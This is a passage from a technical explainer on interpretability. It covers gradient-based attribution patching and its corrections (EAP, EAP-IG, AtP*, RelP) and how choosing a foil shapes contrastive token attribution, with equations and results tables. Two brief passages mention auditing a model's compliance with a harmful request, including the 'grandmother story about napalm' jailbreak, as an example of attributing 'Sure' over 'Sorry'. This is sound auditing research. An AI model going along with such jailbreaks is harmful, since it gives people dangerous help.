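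$$\widehat{E}(a) = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a LD(\boldsymbol{x}_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Suppose an activation is (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean run, and its gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The change is (2, −1), so the estimate is 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. The same three passes give an estimate for every other activation in the model. To estimate the effect of inserting corrupted activations instead, the researcher takes the gradient from the clean run and reverses the subtraction.

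Nanda calculates the compute saved for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four forward passes, or 30,000 times less.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections between components. The input to a component $v$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the effect of corrupting only what $v$ receives from an earlier component $u$ is approximately

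$$\widehat{E}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{v} LD(\boldsymbol{x}_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\nabla_v$ is the gradient at the input of $v$. One gradient serves every connection that leads into $v$, so EAP needs no more passes than attribution patching does.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for a layer's whole vector. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses and then testing them with real patches.

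### Where the gradient misleads

A curve with one variable shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose an attention head copies the name "Mary" to the last position, and adds four times its attention weight on "Mary" to the logit difference. If only the attention score $s$ of that name changes, softmax turns it into a weight along an S-shaped curve:

$$LD(s) = \frac{4}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Let $s$ be 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is 3.99 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, so the real effect of the patch is 1.99. But the slope of the curve at 6 is only about 0.01. Multiplying this by the change of 6 gives an estimate of 0.06, and a researcher would dismiss the head as unimportant. At 0 the slope is 1, so the gradient from the corrupted run gives an estimate of 6, about three times the real effect.

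Kramár and colleagues call the flat case "attention saturation". Many of the important activations that attribution patching missed in Pythia-12B were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed the attention weights.

They also describe a second cause of missed components. A component can affect the output both directly and indirectly through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is off by 10%, at −9.9, the estimated total falls to 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

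In real models, most of the error in these estimates comes from the layers after the patched component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared the curvature of the whole network's response with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

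Gradient estimates also fail when the output measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and unpatched runs. Before any patch, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids this by using task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

The paper found weak agreement between estimated and real effects (R² = 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52) in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The fitted line suggested that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. On two of three tasks, EAP still recovered known circuits better than an automated search based on real patches. A method can find the right connections without estimating their effects accurately, as long as it ranks the important ones high.

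Errors in the sign of an estimate are more serious than errors in its size. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In π0.5, one of these models, attribution patching predicted that directional changes to the input would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but real patching gave a negative effect. For the other changes, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

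### Averaging along the path

Hanna and colleagues address flat gradients with Integrated Gradients, the method that averages the gradient between a reference and the actual input. Their version, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the two prompts' embeddings:

$$\widehat{E}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v LD\Big(\boldsymbol{x}' + \frac{k}{m}(\boldsymbol{x} - \boldsymbol{x}')\Big)$$

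Here $\boldsymbol{x}$ and $\boldsymbol{x}'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. In the example above, if the attention score rose from 0 to 6 in five equal steps, the average slope would give an effect of 1.39. This is still too low, but it is much closer to 1.99 than 0.06 or 6 is.

EAP-IG with five steps takes about five times as long as EAP. It also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it does not rely only on the gradient at the unpatched prompt.

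On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's estimates correlated with real patching results at above 0.8, and always more strongly than EAP's did. But the average error was barely smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the connections was closer to the ranking from real patching. EAP-IG ranked connections better only among roughly the top 50.

EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP. Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit by replacing every connection outside it with its corrupted value and measuring how much of the behaviour survived. On GPT-2's task of choosing between singular and plural verbs, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because they left out the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. EAP-IG gave that connection a high score. But on the task about John and Mary, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the behaviour, while circuits based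 on real patches soon exceeded 80%.

Hanna and colleagues also averaged just the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, which takes less compute than EAP-IG and worked nearly as well. EAP-IG did better only on the verb task.

### Recomputing attention and separating paths

Kramár and colleagues address the two causes of missed components separately. For queries and keys, their method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5 when the corrupted score replaces the clean one. The logit difference is four times the weight, so the estimated effect is 1.99, which matches the true effect. In a real model, the later layers would still introduce some error. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

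To reduce cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, after a small adjustment for the number of layers:

$$\widehat{c}(a) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\widehat{E}_{\ell}(a)\big|$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $\widehat{E}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. Suppose a model has 12 layers and the indirect effect of −9.9 in the earlier example passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 10. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The formula then gives a score of 1.0, so the component is no longer hidden. The score matches the real effect exactly only by coincidence. This step needs a backward pass for every layer, and the absolute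 values discard the sign of the effect.

After ranking components with AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues check them with real patches, starting at the top. Checking an unimportant component that scored high wastes only one run, but they may never check an important component that scored low. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

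The AtP\* experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the other search methods tested, and AtP\* improved on it. Both were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. The protection against cancellation helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts.

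### Correcting estimates with curvature or real patches

*When Attribution Patching Lies* adds a term for the curvature of the network's response:

$$\widehat{E}(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $M$ is the output measure, $\delta$ is the change in the activation, and $H$ is a matrix describing how the gradient changes with the activation. The paper measured the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of real effects. On the task about John and Mary in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced this error from 19.8% to 8.4%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3.5%.

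In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error on the same task from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the patch moved the activations too far for the curvature at the starting point to give an accurate correction. Using five steps reduced the error to 18.0%. On factual recall, the error stayed above 30% in all five models tested, even with five steps.

The correction also takes a lot of compute. By the paper's count, it needs two backward passes for each attention head on each prompt. A real patch needs one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so correcting every head makes little sense. The paper suggests using the size of the curvature term to flag unreliable estimates and correcting only those, but a researcher could equally run real patches on the flagged heads.

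Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real patches to improve even the estimates they don't check. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so their method patches a representative sample, finds the median error and adds it to every unchecked estimate. If the sampled estimates were too low by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, each unchecked estimate would rise by 0.2. The remaining real patches go to the components with the largest estimates.

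With 256 real patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the correction lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time only on checking the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because calculating the shift from the largest estimates alone raised the error in eight of nine settings. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction mainly improved the estimated sizes of the other effects.

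Corrections learned on earlier prompts are riskier. They reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, but raised it by 52% on the task about John and Mary in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the structure of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), estimates the effect of a patch as

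$$\widehat{E}_{\text{RelP}}(a) = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \rho_a$$

where $\rho_a$ is the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. Software can compute it as a gradient while holding certain numbers constant, so RelP still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

LRP's treatment of activation functions shows why this can help. The gradient uses the slope of a function $g$ at the current value $z$, while LRP uses the ratio $g(z)/z$. Many models use SiLU, which has zero slope at about $z = -1.28$. If a patch raises the input from there to 1, the output rises by 1.01. The gradient estimate is zero. The LRP estimate is the ratio, 0.22, times the input change, 2.28, which gives 0.50, about half the real effect. Because SiLU is zero at zero, the ratio is also the average slope between zero and $z$. RelP therefore averages over part of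 the curve, as Integrated Gradients does, but without extra runs. Its average starts from zero rather than from the value in the other prompt, so the estimate can still be wrong.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on the task about John and Mary, using 100 prompt pairs in which the two names swapped roles. The table gives the correlation with real patching for eight models, to two decimal places, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it:

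| Model | MLP outputs | Layer vectors | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
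| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

For the MLPs of GPT-2 large, the correlation with real patching effects was 0.006 for attribution patching, no better than chance, and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains for attention outputs were mostly small, since attribution patching already did well there, and in GPT-2 small RelP was slightly worse. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special LRP rule for attention in these tests. The weakest results came from Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where RelP's highest correlation was 0.62. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates are the right size, since the correlation would still be 1 if every estimate were twice the real effect.

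Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested RelP on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They had developed the same method at about the same time, so their test is not independent. On subject–verb agreement, RelP beat Integrated Gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it.

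The advantage disappeared for larger components. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a public benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and MLPs, which are scored by how far their behaviour departs from the full model's. Averaged over five tasks, RelP and plain EAP both scored 0.08, while EAP-IG scored 0.10 and random selection 0.74 (lower is better). RelP did better than EAP on the harder set of science questions, but worse on the easier set and on another multiple-choice task. The RelP figures come from the best of several variants, so the tie is less favourable to RelP than it appears.

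### A shared backward signal

Researchers developed both LRP and Integrated Gradients to explain predictions in terms of inputs, such as the words of a prompt, and only later used them to estimate patches. Hanna and colleagues note that the formula for EAP is "essentially identical" to gradient × input with a second prompt as the reference. Token heatmaps and patching estimates can both take the form

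$$\text{score} = (a - a_{\text{ref}}) \cdot \rho_a$$

where $\rho_a$ is the signal that a backward pass from the logit difference delivers to $a$, either a gradient or an LRP coefficient. As at the embedding layer, the two differ in the reference, but an improvement to the backward signal can help with both.

Computing a heatmap for "barking" over "crying" on the dog prompt also gives the signal for every activation in the model. One more forward pass, on the baby prompt, is then enough to estimate the effect of inserting each activation from that prompt.

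When Arora and colleagues have no matching second prompt, they combine the two uses by scoring internal neurons against a zero baseline, the way words are scored for a heatmap. RelP still outperforms Integrated Gradients.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the change from one name to another, while a heatmap with a zero reference concerns removing a word completely. A signal may predict the first change well but the second poorly, so the success of RelP does not prove that LRP gives better heatmaps.

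The value of agreement with patching also depends on the prompt pair. Even an estimate that matched patching perfectly would miss any component that does the same thing on both prompts. Restoring and inserting activations can also produce very different rankings of the same heads, so a perfect estimate of one effect could be a poor guide to the other.

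## Choosing the foil

Token heatmaps and patching estimates often start from a logit difference, so their results depend on the foil. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that any two tokens in the vocabulary can form a pair. The formulas give every word of the prompt a score for any pair of tokens, even if nobody has a reason to compare them.

### How the foil sets the question

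Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for a language model have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the question, including which output and which number the scores explain, what stays fixed, and which words may receive a score. Naming a foil changes the number that the scores explain.

In an example from Yin and Neubig, a model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French had written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and then chose "votre", the formal word for "your". Ordinary scores highlighted only words in the English sentence, which doesn't show how formal the French should be. When the foil was "ton", the informal word, the scores also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", which are both formal. With "mon" ("my") as the foil, the contrast would have been about whose dog it was, and the scores would presumably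 have highlighted "your".

A poor foil can produce as clear a heatmap as a good one. Suppose an auditor wants to know why a chatbot complied with a harmful request, and compares "Sure" with the foil "Bonjour". The scores might correctly highlight the English words in the request, but they would explain why the reply was in English, not why the model complied.

Very unlikely foils cause a further problem when the scores use probabilities instead of logits. Suppose that hiding part of the input lowers the target's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the foil's from 0.001 to 0.002. The difference between the two probabilities falls by 0.401, and the target accounts for 0.4 of that, so the foil has almost no effect on the score even though its probability doubled. The logit difference, however, falls by 1.28, and the foil accounts for more than half of that change.

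Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, found this problem in speech translation models. They studied which parts of a recording led a model to choose a feminine word over its masculine form, or the reverse. For English to French, heatmaps based on the difference between the target's and foil's probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with heatmaps that used no foil. When they instead divided the target's probability by the combined probability of target and foil, as Jacovi and colleagues had done, the correlation fell to 0.33.

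### Where foils come from

Researchers have several ways to choose a foil, and each suits a different question:

| Source of the foil | Example of target and foil | What the scores explain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal grammatical pair | "herself" and "himself" after "Katherine can't help" | One grammatical choice | Covers only distinctions that someone has listed |
| The model's runner-up | "computer" and "PC" | The closest decision | The runner-up may be a synonym or another mistake |
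| A corrected answer | A comma and "and", after an instruction to avoid commas | A mistake | No single token may correct the answer |
| A stronger model's choice | A small model's token and a larger model's token | Where the smaller model departs from the larger one | The smaller model may give the foil almost no probability |
| The answer to a corrupted prompt | "Paris" and "Rome" | What changed between two prompts | The foil depends on how the researcher altered the prompt |

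Minimal pairs are useful for testing attribution methods because a rule of grammar identifies the word that ought to matter. In "Katherine can't help herself", that word is "Katherine". Yin and Neubig took their pairs from BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues object that such tests examine one prediction chosen in advance and may overlook uses of context that linguists would not expect.

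The runner-up is the most probable alternative to the target on a particular prompt. To find words that a model confuses more generally, Yin and Neubig measured the probability GPT-2 gave one word where the text had another. They measured each pair in both directions and kept the smaller figure, so that a common word would not seem confusable with everything. Their pairs included "wine" and "grape", "son" and "brother", and "white" and "blue".

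### From a failed answer to a pair of tokens

Tan and colleagues wanted foils that would explain real mistakes. In one of their cases, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without any commas. A small Qwen3 model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The comma became the target and "and" the foil. Their procedure for finding such pairs has four steps:

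1. Four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each read the failed answer and name the token where it first goes wrong. If at least two agree, human annotators check the choice.
2. The researchers look through the failing model's ten most probable tokens at that position and take the highest-ranked one that would plausibly correct the answer. If they find none, they search the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, and as a last resort they work out a suitable token by hand.
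3. They keep the foil only if putting it in place of the error restores a correct continuation.
4. They keep the pair only if the logit difference is greater than 1.

On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases. They came within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%, and annotators approved 86% to 97% of those choices. These rates are far above chance, but a tolerance of three tokens is generous here, because each token is a separate prediction and explaining it may require a different foil.

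Most failures did not survive the procedure. Tan and colleagues started with 926 and kept about 196, roughly one in five. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions, MATH contains mathematics problems, EvalPlus tests programming, and GAIA2 tests assistants that use apps:

| Outcome | IFEval | MATH | EvalPlus | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never stopped writing | 17.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 12% |
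| No identifiable first error | 0% | 6.7% | 43.3% | 5% |
| No valid foil | 67.3% | 37.7% | 36.8% | 68% |
| Logit difference too small | 1.9% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Kept for analysis | 20.8% | 40.7% | 19.6% | 17.0% |

The IFEval column adds up to 107%, so its figures may not all refer to the same set of failures. But the lack of a valid foil was clearly the main reason for losing cases on IFEval and GAIA2.

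The third step probably explains much of this loss. If "and" replaces the comma, a weak model might still write a comma a few words later. The foil would then fail the test, even though it was the better choice at that point. The surviving cases are therefore failures that a single token could repair, and Tan and colleagues' findings from these cases may not apply to mistakes that build up over many steps.

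To test whether the rule could be relaxed, they took 12 random failures and tried three other foils for each. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that pushed hardest towards the error were the same as with the original foil. Two random sets of ten would share only about two tokens in a 54-token prompt, the average length for IFEval. This suggests that a less strict choice of foil would often lead to similar conclusions. But 12 cases are few, and counting shared tokens ignores changes in their order and in the tokens that opposed the error.

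We would also expect high overlap if switching foils barely changed the question. If we replace "and" with "where", we are still asking why the model wrote a comma. But changing the foil for "barking" from "crying" to "walking" moved the highlight from "dog" to "stop".

### Are foils easier to find than second prompts?

Tan and colleagues prefer contrastive attribution to patching partly because a foil leaves the prompt unchanged, while patching needs a suitable pair of prompts, which is often hard to construct, especially for real failures. On GAIA2, for instance, a researcher would have to edit a prompt of about 12,000 tokens so that the model acted correctly while almost everything else stayed the same.

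However, they found no valid foil for 68% of the GAIA2 failures. They also didn't try to write second prompts for the same cases, so their results cannot show whether a foil or a second prompt is easier to find. Naming a foil is certainly easier than writing a matching prompt, but finding one that represents the right behaviour may not be.

A second prompt does have one advantage, which is that the model's answer to it provides the foil.

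### Letting the context supply the foil

Sarti and colleagues use this advantage in PECoRe, a method for finding how a model's output depends on earlier text. They apply it mainly to translation, where the context is the preceding sentences.

In one example, an English sentence says that a mob of market women forced the King and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back to Paris". PECoRe analyses the French translation of the second sentence as follows:

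1. The model translates it with the earlier sentence in view, and renders "they" as "elles", the feminine form.
2. The software removes the earlier sentence and its translation, makes the model follow the same French text, and compares the predicted probabilities at every token. They differ sharply at "elles".
3. Without the context, the model would have written "ils", the masculine form, which is correct for a mixed group. This is the foil.
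4. An attribution method scores the words of the context for their part in the change. The scores point to the "mob of market women", so the model seems to have put the wrong people in the carriage.

The model has to keep the words it has already written, because otherwise the two translations might not line up. In another example, the model wrote "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?") with context and "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" without it. These sentences differ from the first token, and they differ in word order as well as gender. If the model has to start with "Sont-" without context, it continues with "ils", which is a proper foil for "elles".

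Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted the method for systems that look up documents before answering a question. Their version, MIRAGE, scores each context token by

$$S(c_j) = \big\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y) - p(y^{\setminus c})\big) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $c_j$ is the token's embedding, $y$ is the token the model wrote, and $y^{\setminus c}$ is the one it would have written without the documents. The double bars denote the length of the gradient vector, so this is a version of contrastive gradient norm. Both probabilities come from the run that includes the documents, so removing the documents only selects the foil, and the scores use an output contrast.

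For the carriage example, Sarti and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. Its gradient shows how this differs from naming one foil. If $p$ is a token's probability with the context and $q$ its probability without, then

$$\nabla_{c_j} D = \sum_y \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\nabla_{c_j}\,p(y)$$

Every token in the vocabulary contributes. Tokens that the context made more probable act as targets, and tokens that it made less probable act as foils. Suppose the context raised "elles" from 10% to 60% and lowered "ils" from 80% to 30%. Their weights would be 1.8 and −1.0, and tokens whose probability hadn't changed would have a weight of zero.

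Removing context can reveal unexpected errors that a list of minimal grammatical pairs would probably not include. One model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", but wrote only "26" without the preceding text. PECoRe traced the colon to a time of day, "10:00", in the previous sentence.

The automatic foil may not be a sensible alternative. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the word "few" in a document led the model to write "smaller" instead of "PC". An adjective and a noun are not rival answers to a question, so the contrast mixes differences in grammar with differences in meaning. If removing the documents leaves the model's first choice unchanged, the target and foil are the same token, and the MIRAGE formula gives every word a score of zero.

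MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens. On 1,144 test examples in five languages, its citations agreed with human judgements 83% of the time without calibration. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text supports another reached 84% using machine translation. The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it, so the agreement is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

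An auditor could use the same approach on an open-weights model to study a jailbreak such as the grandmother story about napalm. Without the story, the model would open with a refusal such as "Sorry", which would serve as the foil. The scores would then show which parts of the story favoured "Sure" over "Sorry". The auditor would still have to decide what counts as the story, and removing more or less of the prompt could produce a different foil.

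### Foils that need the same evidence

Yin and Neubig asked which foils are interchangeable. For each target word, they paired each of 500 Wikipedia sentences with 10,000 foils, the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary, producing five million explanations. They joined each foil's scores on all 500 sentences into one vector, then clustered foils with similar vectors. For foils in the same cluster, similar parts of the input make GPT-2 more likely to predict the target instead of the foil.

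Many groups matched a grammatical distinction. With "he" as the target, one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". The nearest neighbours of "she" among GPT-2's word embeddings were less consistent and included "he", "they" and "it". With "page" as the target, one group consisted of plural nouns, including "tabs", "doors" and "teeth", which have little in common except that they can't follow "a".

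One target can also have several groups of foils. For "black", one group contained other colours and another contained nationalities and regions, such as "Asian", "Italian" and "European". In a sentence about general relativity that continues with black holes, the word "relativity" helped the model choose "black" over other colours.

Some groups were less coherent, such as one for the adverb "back" that contained "the", "to", "it" and "not". Yin and Neubig also present selected examples, without measuring how many groups had a clear meaning. Still, an auditor can use the method as a practical check on a foil. If several alternatives produce similar scores, any of them will do. Otherwise, the auditor is answering a different question with each foil.

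### Answers longer than one token

A logit difference compares single tokens, but the alternatives people care about are often longer than one token. If two answers begin with the same tokens, a researcher can compare them at the first token where they differ. In one of Tan and colleagues' programming cases, the model wrote "(a" after "range" when it should have written "(min", and that choice determined whether the program worked.

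Whole answers can be compared by multiplying their token probabilities, which gives the probability of each full sequence, but this tends to penalise long answers. Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.5, and another has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.5 and 0.45, so the shorter answer ranks higher. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) instead scores each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. This is equivalent to comparing 0.5 with 0.67, so the longer answer ranks higher. Which answer counts as the runner-up can therefore depend on the formula.

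Another problem arises when one word is the beginning of another. Conti and colleagues describe a model that translated "student" into Italian as "studentessa", the feminine form, which it produced as two tokens, "studente" and "ssa". Multiplying the token probabilities gave 0.899 for the feminine form and 0.908 for the masculine "studente", so the masculine form looked more likely even though the model had produced the feminine. But the figure for "studente" included every case in which "ssa" followed. After Conti and colleagues accounted for the probability that the word ended there, the masculine form scored 0.004.

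Such reversals were rare (fewer than ten in the data), and the correction made no significant difference to how well the heatmaps predicted changes of gender. Averaging by length did significantly worse than either alternative for French, but not for Spanish or Italian.

For longer answers, one must also choose which words can receive a score, because after the first token the model predicts each part of an answer partly from the parts before it. In one of Nguyen's experiments, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution, and the user's question received 25%. These figures correctly describe how the model predicted the next token, but someone who wanted to know which words of the prompt led to the answer could wrongly conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. For that purpose, Nguyen recommends holding the generated text fixed and scoring only the prompt. When two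 long alternatives are compared, the text of each should be held fixed.

### Synonyms and sets of foils

People often choose a foil for its meaning, but a model's probabilities are for particular wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 assigns "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but assigns "U.S. of A." a lower one because that name is so rare. With "Canada" as the target and "U.S. of A." as the foil, the logit difference would partly reflect how people usually write the name of the United States.

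*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that synonyms can't change which answer ranks first if all the wordings outside the listed options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if two options have 55% and 35%, the remaining 10% could not put the second one ahead, though it could still change the size of the difference.

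Holtzman and colleagues correct for rare wordings by dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". For two single-token answers, this amounts to subtracting the logit difference on the neutral prompt from the one on the real prompt, which is an input contrast. The correction gives a fairer measure of how much the question itself favoured one answer. But it subtracts the same number whichever word of the real prompt we erase, so it doesn't change the words' scores.

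Another solution is to put all the wordings of each choice in a set and compare the sets' total probabilities, as some studies of refusal do:

$$\log \frac{\sum_{t \in T} p_t}{\sum_{f \in F} p_f}$$

Here $T$ is the set of targets and $F$ the set of foils. In gradient-based scores, each foil's weight is its share of the total probability of $F$. If "Sorry" has a probability of 6%, "Unfortunately" 3% and "Regrettably" 1%, their weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. A rare wording therefore has little influence, whereas averaging the three logits would give it as much weight as the others.

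The members of a set have to represent the same choice. "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I can certainly help", so it doesn't belong in a set of refusals unless the comparison includes the words that follow. Combining "crying" and "walking" as foils for "barking" would mix the evidence from "dog" with the evidence from "stop", in proportions that depend on each foil's probability. Scoring the foils separately first would reveal this mixing.

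## Whether contrast makes token scores more faithful

A well-chosen foil makes the question precise, but the resulting scores can still be wrong. The case for contrastive scores rests on three claims: that they match the words people expect to matter better than ordinary scores do, that they differ from ordinary scores, and that they better predict how the output changes when the prompt changes. Testing whether the scores are faithful requires experiments that change the prompt, because comparing them with a list of expected words or with ordinary scores cannot show this.

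### Matching the words that grammar requires

Yin and Neubig used their BLiMP sentence pairs to compare token scores with expected evidence on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model from 2021 with 2.7 billion parameters. The grammatical word was the target and the ungrammatical one was the foil. For each type of sentence, they wrote a rule to identify the expected evidence, which is the word that determines which of the two is grammatical.

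They measured the match in three ways. The dot product adds up the scores of the evidence words. "Probes needed" counts how many words rank above the highest-ranked evidence word. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average across sentences of 1 divided by that word's rank, so a perfect score is 1. If the word ranks first in one sentence and fourth in another, the MRR is (1 + ¼)/2, or 0.625.

The paper's text mentions 12 types of sentence, but its tables list 11. Averaging the MRR over those 11 types gives these results, with ordinary scores before the arrow and contrastive scores after it:

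| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Contrast raised the average MRR in all six comparisons, but only by 0.01 to 0.12. By sentence type, it raised the MRR in 41 of 66 comparisons. The random baseline is high because the prompts are short. In "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", the model's only input when it predicts "hasn't" is "Jeffrey", so even random scores rank the right word first.

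The gains from contrast depend on how far the evidence is from the prediction. In GPT-2, contrast improved all three methods on every type of sentence where the evidence was, on average, at least two tokens back. Where the evidence usually came directly before the prediction, contrast improved only 2 of 12 results. In sentences such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where "this" rules out "mice", it lowered the MRR of gradient × input from 0.98 to 0.51. With an adjective in between, as in "this upset child", it raised the MRR from 0.35 to 0.45. Ordinary scores tend to highlight the last word before the prediction whatever the question, so their success with "this mouse" is probably due in part to the position of "this".

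Yin and Neubig likewise report that the gain from contrast grew with the distance of the evidence in most cases. But the pattern was much weaker in GPT-Neo, where contrast improved 12 of 21 results with more distant evidence and 6 of 12 with adjacent evidence.

The three measures can also give conflicting results. For GPT-2's choice between "herself" and "himself", contrast raised the MRR of gradient × input from 0.47 to 0.79 but lowered the dot product from 0.08 to −0.02. The name that determines the gender therefore tended to rank higher, even though its average score was slightly negative.

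*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* repeats the test on several GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. ALTI-Logit and its simpler version, which skips the mixing step, matched the evidence better than gradients and erasure did. ALTI-Logit's advantage was clearest on subject-verb agreement, where the subject is often far from the verb. The paper compares contrastive methods only with each other, so it does not show what the foil contributed.

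Arras and colleagues later found that that paper had counted the first subject in a sentence as the evidence for subject–verb agreement, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. They blame this error for the gap between the earlier MRR of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small and their own 0.81. That gap is larger than any of the average gains from contrast in the table above.

Their corrected test covers about 29,000 sentences and includes Llama 3.2 models from 2024. All the scores are again contrastive:

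| Method | MRR on GPT-2 small | MRR on Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Contrastive gradient × input did no better than random on GPT-2 small and only slightly better on Llama. Naming a foil is therefore not enough to make a weak method faithful, and the choice of method may matter more than whether to use a foil.

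### Why this is mainly a test of plausibility

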